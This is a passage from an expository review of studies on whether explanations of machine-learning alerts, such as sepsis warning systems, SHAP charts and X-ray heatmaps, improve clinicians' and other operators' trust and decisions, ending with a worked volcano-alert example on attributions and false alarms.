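Users of a second sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), were much more positive. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months. All 20 preferred it to the rule-based alert it had replaced, which had kept firing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

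None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning. TREWS had learned combinations of risk factors from five years of patient data, but some believed it checked readings against fixed limits, as the old system had. They also did not think that understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. The alert page listed the measurements the model used and starred those that mattered most for that patient. The software chose which to star by replacing each value with the population average and recording how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians had little time to explore this feature.

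Clinicians said they also came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient, hearing colleagues or heads of department recommend it, and seeing accounts of how its developers built and validated it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation resembled the doctor's own. Before the launch, the deployment team had explained what information TREWS used, and clinicians could question its design and have its sensitivity adjusted.

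These findings count against the strong form of the argument from trust, in which operators won't use a model they can't follow. The clinicians still wanted to know whom the system had been tested on, what it was for and how well it worked, which are facts about the model as a whole. These facts help an operator estimate the PPV for local patients. The decision rule requires that estimate, and a list of starred features does not supply it.

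TREWS alerts were also easy to check. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers changed the system to alert only once a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find something wrong. Henry and colleagues think this probably contributed to the trust they found, and warn that clinicians may reject predictions that come too early to verify. Clinicians suggested that evidence from clinical trials could persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, as could the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

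HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared TREWS and that the system can now detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The interviews from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence about how clinicians will respond to such alerts, because they concern a version that sent alerts only after trouble was visible. They also come from one hospital, and the researchers who ran the study had worked on the system.

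### Wanting reasons when the alert is a surprise

In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) report more demand for explanation. They interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribing providers who had used CONCERN, a system in use at two Massachusetts hospitals, for one to six months. CONCERN predicts deterioration from nurses' record-keeping, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check vital signs more often and write more notes. The model also learns from the words in the notes. It shows a green, yellow or red circle, and a click opens a page with five categories of input and the relative importance of each.

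Clinicians wanted to know how the model worked in general and what had changed the score for a particular patient. Many hoped to find the one vital sign that had changed a patient's status to yellow. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a score from this kind of model often has no single cause, so an explanation that named one would be easy to use but wrong.

Other participants said they needed no detail, because CONCERN was only one item among many in their assessment. This may partly explain why the two sets of interviews differ, since someone who treats a red circle as a reason to look at the patient needs less detail than someone who would start treatment because of it. The systems also worked differently. TREWS sent alerts only after a physical sign appeared, whereas CONCERN could turn red because of a pattern in the paperwork. Schwartz and colleagues also built their interviews around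 a theory of trust in which understanding is one of the main components, so they were more likely to hear about it.

Nobody in the CONCERN interviews asked for an accuracy figure without prompting. Clinicians judged accuracy mainly by whether the colour matched their own impression of the patient, and they trusted the system less when it didn't. Nurses would fully trust a system that always matched their impressions, but it would give them no new information. An alert can improve a decision only when it differs from what the operator already thinks, and operators are least inclined to believe those alerts.

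Explanations could therefore be most useful when an operator disagrees with an alert, and intensive care clinicians in Australia also saw their value there. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses. The participants saw an on-screen prototype with two cases drawn from real patient data, and none had used a machine-learning alert at work. They valued explanations most for complex patients and unfamiliar situations. They expected junior staff to use explanations more, partly to learn, and senior staff to consult them mainly when an alert did not fit their expectations. A review of sepsis care, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, similarly found that clinicians valued predictions when the available data were inconclusive.

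For each of the two patients, the prototype showed two lists of the main factors behind the prediction, each made by a different explanation method. In one case, the first list put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top, and the second list left it out. In the other case, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently. These disagreements did not trouble the clinicians much. Several said that an accurate prediction mattered more to them than an accurate explanation, and that either list would lead them to examine the patient.

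That response is sensible if an explanation is only a prompt to go to the bedside. But a clinician who would act the same way on two conflicting explanations of the model has not used either to decide whether the model is right, so the explanation gave little justification for the alert. In one case, a senior doctor preferred the second method because it fitted what the doctor already believed, applying the same test of agreement to the explanation.

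Both predictions in the study were correct, so the interviews could not show whether conflicting explanations would have helped anyone catch a false alert. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust and become less important with experience. This fits what Henry and colleagues heard from established users. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, about a system nobody had used, so their own evidence for a change over time consists of participants' expectations.

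### Can clinicians read a SHAP chart?

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 nurses and 15 providers could follow explanations, since operators might neglect explanations they find hard to follow. Each participant saw eight displays from an FDA-authorised sepsis test, based on real patients, with and without SHAP values. Participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the display that included the values.

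The study is good evidence that feature attributions are not too technical for clinical staff, at least on a well-designed display. It does not show whether attributions would improve staff decisions, which would require a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without them. The unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who are shown an extra display feature and asked about its benefits have little reason to object.

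*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 preprint by Brown, Oguss and colleagues, compared three kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. The rule, such as "if lactate was above 1.4 and heart rate above 92, then high risk", gave conditions sufficient to keep the prediction high almost whatever the other readings were. The study used five synthetic patients whom a deep-learning model had rated at high risk of deterioration. Participants were 39 nurses and doctors from two American university health systems, who rated statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

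| Kind of explanation | "It increased my trust in the model" | "It increased my understanding of the model" | "I understood the explanation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Attribution came first each time, but the three kinds differ by only around a fifth of a point. All the averages lie between neutral and mild agreement, far from the unanimity that Watson and colleagues found. Participants had a clearer preference about length, with 30 of the 39 wanting to see only the few most important features. Doctors rated explanations as more important after using them, but nurses did not change their view. Brown and colleagues suggest that doctors use explanations to reason through a diagnosis, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation would not alter.

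Every patient in the study was at high risk, and an expert clinician had confirmed that each appeared so. Greater trust in the model was therefore appropriate in all five cases. The study could not test whether explanations also lower participants' trust when the model is wrong, as calibrated trust requires.

### Forecasters and security analysts

Unlike nurses, weather forecasters already work with many models and see how each performs day after day. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about new AI guidance. Some assessed a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that gives the probability of severe hail. Others assessed a neural network that classifies storm type. The interviewers asked about the technique, its training, input variables, performance and developers,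 and about being able to interact with its output. They found that forecasters come to regard guidance as trustworthy over time, rather than when it is first introduced. This agrees with the TREWS interviews and suggests that a description of the model at launch can be only part of what forecasters need.

Security analysts have asked more strongly for the reasons behind an alert. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, a short Norwegian study from 2022, Eriksson and Grov interviewed analysts about alerts explained with SHAP and LIME. They found that these methods could help by showing which features and information mattered for a particular alert. *Too Much to Trust?*, by Rastogi and colleagues in 2025, combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews. Participants said they would accept explained outputs even from a less accurate model if the explanation seemed relevant and was backed by evidence.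 They wanted context for an alert, not only a result on a dashboard.

The Australian clinicians had put accuracy ahead of explanation, so the two groups appear to disagree. One reason may be that a clinician can examine the patient regardless of the explanation, while an analyst has to find the relevant records among a great many. An explanation that identifies the right connection or file shortens that search and can be the first step of the cross-check. But accepting lower accuracy in exchange for a convincing explanation is risky, because a wrong alert can also come with a plausible explanation.

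People in all three occupations asked for information in the terms they use at work. The intensive care clinicians wanted trends in breathing rate and blood pressure. One senior nurse saw no value in an explanation that cited the length of the patient's stay, since everyone knows that long stays bring complications. The explanation might have accurately reflected the model's reasoning, but it gave the nurse nothing to investigate.

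### What people say and what they do

Interviews and surveys record what operators believe they do, and several of these studies contain signs that they act differently. Some doctors at Duke did not trust a Sepsis Watch prediction but still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. If asked whether the alert had changed how they managed the patient, these doctors could fairly have said no, so the low figures that Ginestra and colleagues report may understate the effect of an alert on attention. The Duke nurses praised the system's accuracy but sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before phoning a doctor, which used up some of the time that an early prediction was meant to gain.

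Knowing a model's inputs can change operators' behaviour in unintended ways. Some nurses who used CONCERN said they had changed, or would change, their record-keeping to make the score match their own view of the patient. If a nurse writes extra notes to turn the circle red, a doctor who treats the colour as a second opinion counts the nurse's opinion twice. The model would also become less reliable, because it was trained on records from nurses who were not trying to influence its score.

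Brown and colleagues measured one behaviour directly by asking participants to rank, before and after each explanation, the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk. Participants changed the rank of 0.81 features on average after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. When asked at the end, they reported that attributions had influenced them, but their ratings for rules and counterfactuals were too close to neutral to show any influence, even though they had changed their rankings after seeing both. A changed ranking does not show that a participant would change the patient's treatment, and the study did not establish whether the new rankings were better.

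The best record of how operators respond to alerts comes from TREWS. Over two years at five hospitals, it issued 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They did so within an hour for 53% of the alerts and within three hours for 73%. Henry and colleagues say that most comparable systems report responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff.

This record may reflect the accuracy of the alerts as well as the trust that clinicians described in the interviews. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, whereas studies of similar rule-based criteria at other hospitals found sepsis in fewer than 20% of flagged patients. At 38%, responding to every alert is worthwhile if a missed case does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A clinician who knew only that figure would have good reason to respond,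 even without any particular trust in the system.

TREWS also prompted clinicians to confirm, dismiss or pause each alert, and a dismissal alone could count as an evaluation. All users had the starred features on their screens, so the record can't show whether clinicians would have acted differently without the stars or with a fuller explanation in their place.

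## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

To find out whether an explanation such as the starred measurements in TREWS helps, researchers have to show the same system output to some people with the explanation and to others without it, then compare their decisions. Some of the outputs have to be wrong, because a good explanation should make people more likely to accept correct outputs and less likely to accept wrong ones.

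### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose nurses on a ward receive 200 alerts, of which 10 are true, a PPV of 5%. As in the earlier examples, an unnecessary response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. The invented figures below compare two kinds of explanation. A persuasive explanation is equally convincing whether the alert is true or false, while a discriminating one tends to be less convincing when the alert is false.

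| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system (0 to 10) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Responses to the 10 true alerts | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Responses to the 190 false alerts | 38 | 95 | 19 |
| Total loss | 74 | 113 | 37 |

With the persuasive explanation, nurses trust the system more and catch two more events, but they also make 57 more unnecessary responses. Their total loss is 113, compared with 90 if they ignored every alert. The discriminating explanation halves the original loss, although trust stays the same and nurses respond to fewer alerts overall. Choosing an explanation by surveying nurses' trust would therefore favor the persuasive one, even though it leads to a greater loss.

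In general, let p be the PPV, and let Δ_true and Δ_false be the changes in the share of true and false alerts that operators act on. The explanation reduces the total loss when

$$p \times \Delta_{\text{true}} \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times \Delta_{\text{false}} \times C_{\text{false}}$$

At a PPV of 5% and the costs above, a rise of one percentage point in responses to false alerts cancels the benefit of a rise of about two points in responses to true ones. If a system is nearly always right, though, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement. In an extreme case, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that made them accept everything would have scored well.

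Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants also gave, which includes mistakes they would have made unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, counts only cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. There were few such cases, and the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed the losses.

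*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI assistance on questions where the model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Since accuracy did not fall even when the AI was wrong, this form of assistance did no measurable harm overall, though the paper treats the gap between the two gains as a sign of over-reliance.

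People can also reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found this under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. Research summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that contrastive explanations, which set out why one answer fits better than another, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Whether they are worth using depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

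### A biased model, with and without heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment that meets both requirements. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

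Participants first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Participants were right 73.0% of the time without help. The table shows how much accuracy changed from that baseline, with the 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data).

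| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered participants' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss. With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have left about four points of the loss.

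Average accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both models, as we would expect if explanations help. But the experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that showing clinicians what a model relied on is enough to protect them from its errors.

The heatmaps could help clinicians spot a biased model if they knew how to read them. One such model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density common at that age, Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To catch the error, a clinician would have had to notice that the marked area had nothing to do with pneumonia, disregard the prediction and rely on their own reading of the case. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who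 does not expect such bias could easily mistake an odd highlight for a subtle finding they had missed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more training, or explanations in words instead of images, might help.

One test of specialists also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The small gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the neurosurgeons saw the three versions in that order.

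*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), from ETH Zurich, compared domain experts who had black-box predictions with experts who also had heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps. Heatmaps hardly helped on chest X-rays, however, and any account of the mixed evidence has to explain this difference.

### Treatment advice that clinicians followed in part

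An experimenter can score a diagnosis as right or wrong, but much of what an operator does after an alert is harder to score because several responses may be reasonable. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such a decision with 24 intensive care clinicians. For sepsis patients from a historical database, the clinicians decided whether to increase, decrease or leave unchanged both intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

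The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates would lead to the best survival. Each participant treated four patients in random order. The first decision had no AI advice, the second came with a recommendation in words, the third added a SHAP chart and the fourth replaced the chart with a ranking of five alternative treatments.

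The SHAP chart improved clinicians' opinion of the advice but barely changed their choices. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart than with only words, and rated its boost to their confidence in their own choice 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time in every condition with advice, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation.

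Each condition had only 24 decisions, so 42% is ten decisions and 33% is eight, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. Clinicians always saw the SHAP chart after the plain recommendation, so some of the rise in their ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the tool. More agreement with the AI would not necessarily have been better, because nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, and Sivaraman and colleagues had picked cases where the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

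The chart also did not show what clinicians wanted to know, which was why patients in a particular group should have fluids instead of vasopressors. It showed only which measurements had put the patient into that group. One clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen test result would favour fluids, and rejected the advice. An explanation can thus make people less likely to accept advice, but in this case no one can say whether rejecting it was right.

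The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud were more informative than the agreement rate. Seven of the 24 ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 took an approach that Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might take the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, change the dose, or agree with a treatment but postpone it. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI advice, they followed the recommendation for one treatment but not the other. They used the explanations more than the other clinicians did, weighing them as evidence alongside their own view.

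Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or the effect of raising the patient's legs on blood flow. One said they would resolve a disagreement with the AI in exactly this way. A nurse who remeasures blood pressure after an alert is doing something similar. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not record this.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a follow-up study with 25 physicians, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should look at how each piece of information affects a clinician's reasoning. They tested eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done, and found that different kinds prompted different steps, such as resolving a contradiction or considering another plan. This approach is useful for designing displays, but researchers still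 need to check whether decisions improve, because a clinician can consider more alternatives and still choose a worse one.

### Two sepsis interfaces and a wrong prediction

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) examined whether more explanation is better. In an experiment from April to June 2025, seventeen clinicians assessed sepsis risk with two versions of a prediction system. One version gave a fixed summary of the most important features with a short clinical interpretation, while the other was interactive and let clinicians query the model in several ways. Each clinician saw three patients with each version, and the system's prediction was correct for two of them and deliberately wrong for one.

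Average accuracy after seeing the prediction was almost the same, at 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive version. But clinicians moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on correct predictions and fell on wrong ones, by as much as 40 percentage points for a false positive in the interactive version. These losses aren't visible in the average because two predictions in three were correct. In an alerting system with a low PPV, most alerts are false, so the same tendency would harm most of the decisions operators make about them.

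Experience in intensive care mattered more than the interface. Among clinicians who had it, 86% resisted the wrong prediction with either version. Among the others, 50% did so with the fixed summary and only 20% with the interactive version. Clinicians also became more confident after using the interactive version, but not correspondingly more accurate. These results are worrying because the Australian clinicians expected less experienced staff to use explanations most.

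These percentages correspond to six of seven experienced clinicians, and to five and then two of the ten others, so the results for the two interfaces differed by only three clinicians. Because Fredriksdotter and colleagues didn't test a version without an explanation, their results can't show whether either interface was better than a prediction alone. They do show that clinicians can follow a wrong answer even with a detailed explanation in front of them.

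The fixed summary was easier to use and took less time and mental effort. Participants suggested combining it with the interactive version, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend showing a simple summary by default, with interactive features on request. Operators with a few minutes per alert have good reason to start with the summary because it saves time and effort, even if the difference in how well participants resisted wrong predictions turns out to be due to chance.

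### What a trial of a display can show

All these experiments used past or invented cases, where a wrong decision harmed nobody. A trial on a working ward gives better evidence about patients, but its result depends on what the researchers vary. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested CoMET, a display that uses bedside monitor data to continuously update an estimate of the patient's risk of deteriorating, in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*.

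The team had set out its plan in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021). Every two months, the researchers would randomly assign beds on a hospital floor for heart patients to either standard care plus the display or standard care alone. They expected about 10,400 admissions over 20 months. Their main outcome was the number of hours patients spent free of events such as an emergency transfer to intensive care.

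This design compares beds with a risk display to beds without one, so it cannot show whether staff needed to understand the score. If patients with the display did better, the score could be responsible, or the screen might have made staff look at those patients more often. If they did no better, the score might have been inaccurate, or staff might have lacked a useful response to it. To test whether understanding the score matters, the trial would need a third group of beds with the same score and an explanation.

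Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, studied the same software in a children's intensive care unit. Cardiac arrests became less frequent after the unit introduced it, but the fall was not statistically significant. This comparison has the same limitation as the trial, and other changes in care could also have affected the number of arrests.

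### What the meta-analyses found

Experiments on explanation are often small, so it helps to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same researchers later built a system in which AI agents find new studies and extract their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings from 1,955 results in 420 papers, all on generative AI.

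Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). A g of 0.64 means the average person with AI help would do better than about 74% of people working alone, if scores follow a normal distribution.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
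| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments that included an explanation | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

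The two analyses differ on the effect of explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found so little effect that they suggested researchers give the subject less attention. The 2026 result is more favourable, but it is a weak basis for adding explanations to alerts because the experiments with and without explanations were separate, and may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and say it does not establish cause. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many alert systems.

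People may also improve more on their unaided scores by agreeing with the AI more often, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people most where the AI alone was better than they were. In those experiments, an explanation that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores even if it also made them accept more of its mistakes.

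Experiments that vary the explanation but not the prediction avoid the problem of comparing different studies. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people given no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. *From Text to Trust* tested a newer kind of explanation, an analysis written by a large language model. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, and some also saw the analysis. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

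Research on trust is just as mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise it. As the invented ward shows, this is not enough to recommend them, because a clear and relevant explanation of a false alert could also raise trust.

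### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The leading account of these mixed results, from work by Fok and Weld and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is that an explanation helps when it makes checking an output less work than doing the task unaided. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 7,387 takes a while by hand, but anyone told that the answer is 83 × 89 can check it in under a minute. Being told that the last digit had the most influence on the software's answer would not help.

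People may accept an answer unchecked even when checking it is faster than doing the task unaided. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and accepting a wrong answer adds 30 minutes of later work. Accepting it unchecked then adds six minutes on average. If the task takes ten minutes unaided and a check takes eight, a busy person will still accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, checking becomes the best choice. Operators can also ignore an alert, so checking it must also take less time than they would expect to lose by ignoring it.

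This account fits the contrast between the factory and the X-rays fairly well. A heatmap on a product image directs an expert to one place, where a fault may be easy to see. With a heatmap on a chest X-ray, the clinician still has to do nearly all the original work of deciding what the marked shadow means and weighing it against the symptoms and laboratory results. On this account, the written analyses in *From Text to Trust* would also bring little benefit, because participants could not look up the person's income or future behaviour.

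Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks, both from a single research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Ease of checking may also be part of the reason, since someone who knows birds can compare a suggested species with the photograph, while someone reading a hotel review has little to check the AI's answer against.

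The sepsis studies fit this account less well. Clinicians could not check the AI Clinician's advice when they had to decide, so the account correctly predicts that explanations would barely change their choices. It does not explain why the same explanations raised their confidence. In the experiment by Fredriksdotter and colleagues, the interactive version took more time and effort. This does not seem to have discouraged less experienced clinicians from checking, since they spent the extra time. More of them still followed the wrong prediction, perhaps because they were learning about the model when they needed to learn about the patient.

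Jabbour and colleagues' biased model exposes another gap. Noticing that a heatmap highlights bone takes a few seconds, but most participants didn't know that a model could be biased in this way. The account can accommodate this by counting the expertise required as part of the difficulty of checking, but then it risks explaining every result after the fact, because whenever an explanation fails, someone can say that checking was too hard. A proper test would measure how long people take to check an output with and without the explanation, and how often they get it right, before predicting whether their decisions will improve.

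The chemical plant experiments come closer to such a test because Manzey and colleagues controlled what checking involved. But their participants checked conclusive raw data, so an explanation would have a similar effect only if it quickly led the operator to equally conclusive evidence.

Operators can check some alerts against other evidence. A security analyst can open the file that an explanation names, and a nurse can repeat a suspicious blood pressure reading. But when an early warning concerns a patient who still looks well, the evidence to confirm it may not exist yet. Even a good explanation of the model's reasons can't make that evidence appear sooner, though the nurse may learn from it which reading to take again in an hour.

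## Can an explanation help tell a false alert from a true one, or show why an event was missed?

An operator often knows something about an alert that is not in the model's data, such as that a technician has just moved a sensor or that a company's offices are shut for a holiday. An explanation can help the operator tell a false alert from a true one if it shows how much such a fact matters to the score. A missed event is harder to explain because it raised no alert, so nobody saw an explanation.

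### A tiltmeter serviced that morning

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a volcano will erupt within 48 hours from tremor, gas output and the tilt of the ground, which can change as magma rises. It issues an alert at 50%. The model adds up its evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and a total of s corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A total of zero therefore means a probability of 50%, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the model issues an alert with the following SHAP attribution. All the numbers are invented.

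| | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| Tremor | +1.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Ground tilt | +2.5 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Gas | +0.2 | +0.2 | 55% |

The operator knows that a technician serviced the tiltmeter that morning, and moving a tiltmeter can produce a reading that looks like swelling ground. Without the tilt term the total is −2.3, or 9%, far below the alert threshold.

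Before seeing the attribution, the operator knew about the service but not whether it mattered to the alert. If tilt had contributed +0.2 and gas +2.5, removing the tilt term would have left the probability at 50%, and the service would have given little reason to doubt the alert. The attribution helped because the operator could combine it with a fact the model lacked. An operator who had not heard about the service would have seen a strong tilt signal and might have trusted the alert more.

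The correction removes evidence for an eruption but provides no evidence against one, because the ground may also have tilted. The corrected probability of 9% is still five times the baseline. Under the decision rule, it justifies a response if a missed eruption would do more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A reading from a second tiltmeter would now be more useful than any further detail about the model.

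Subtracting a term is also only approximate when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. SHAP splits the joint effect of two inputs equally between them, so models that behave quite differently without the tilt reading can produce the same attribution:

| How the model combines tremor and tilt | Tremor alone | Tilt alone | Both | Total without tilt | Probability |
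|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They simply add up | +1.5 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.3 | 9% |
| They reinforce each other | +0.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 | −3.3 | 4% |
| They largely overlap | +2.5 | +3.5 | +4.0 | −1.3 | 21% |

The operator can't tell from the attribution which row applies. Rerunning the model with the tilt reading marked as missing would give the right figure in every case, if the model can handle a missing reading.

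The terms also depend on how the explanation is set up. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) compared attributions with the known workings of a transparent model. The attributions were reliable but sensitive to the background dataset, the cases that supply the baseline. A volcano team could get different terms by taking its baseline from a restless year instead of a quiet one.

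How faithfully an explanation reflects the model also depends on the attribution method. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one neural network, which sorts security alerts at Tallinn University of Technology into important and irrelevant. To measure faithfulness, they reset random groups of inputs and checked whether the model's output changed as the attributions implied. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, DeepLIFT averaged 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients 0.18. The ranking may differ for other models, but an operator who subtracts a term from an unfaithful attribution could move further from the model's true answer.

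### Four causes of false alerts

The serviced tiltmeter is an example of a sensor fault. False alerts have other causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example at a volcano | What an explanation can reveal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A technician moves the tiltmeter | One doubtful reading accounts for most of the score | Fix or exclude the sensor; give the software the maintenance times |
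| Harmless event that looks alike | A distant earthquake shakes the station | Which pattern raised the score, but not what produced it | Add data that separates the two, such as an earthquake catalogue |
| Threshold too low | Ordinary restlessness lifts the score just over the limit | Very little | Raise the threshold and accept more misses |
| Changed conditions | Tremor settles at a higher level than in the training data | The same input dominates one false alert after another | Retrain the model on recent data |

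The wrong repair can do harm. For example, if a team responds to a faulty tiltmeter by raising the alert threshold, it will miss more eruptions without fixing the instrument.

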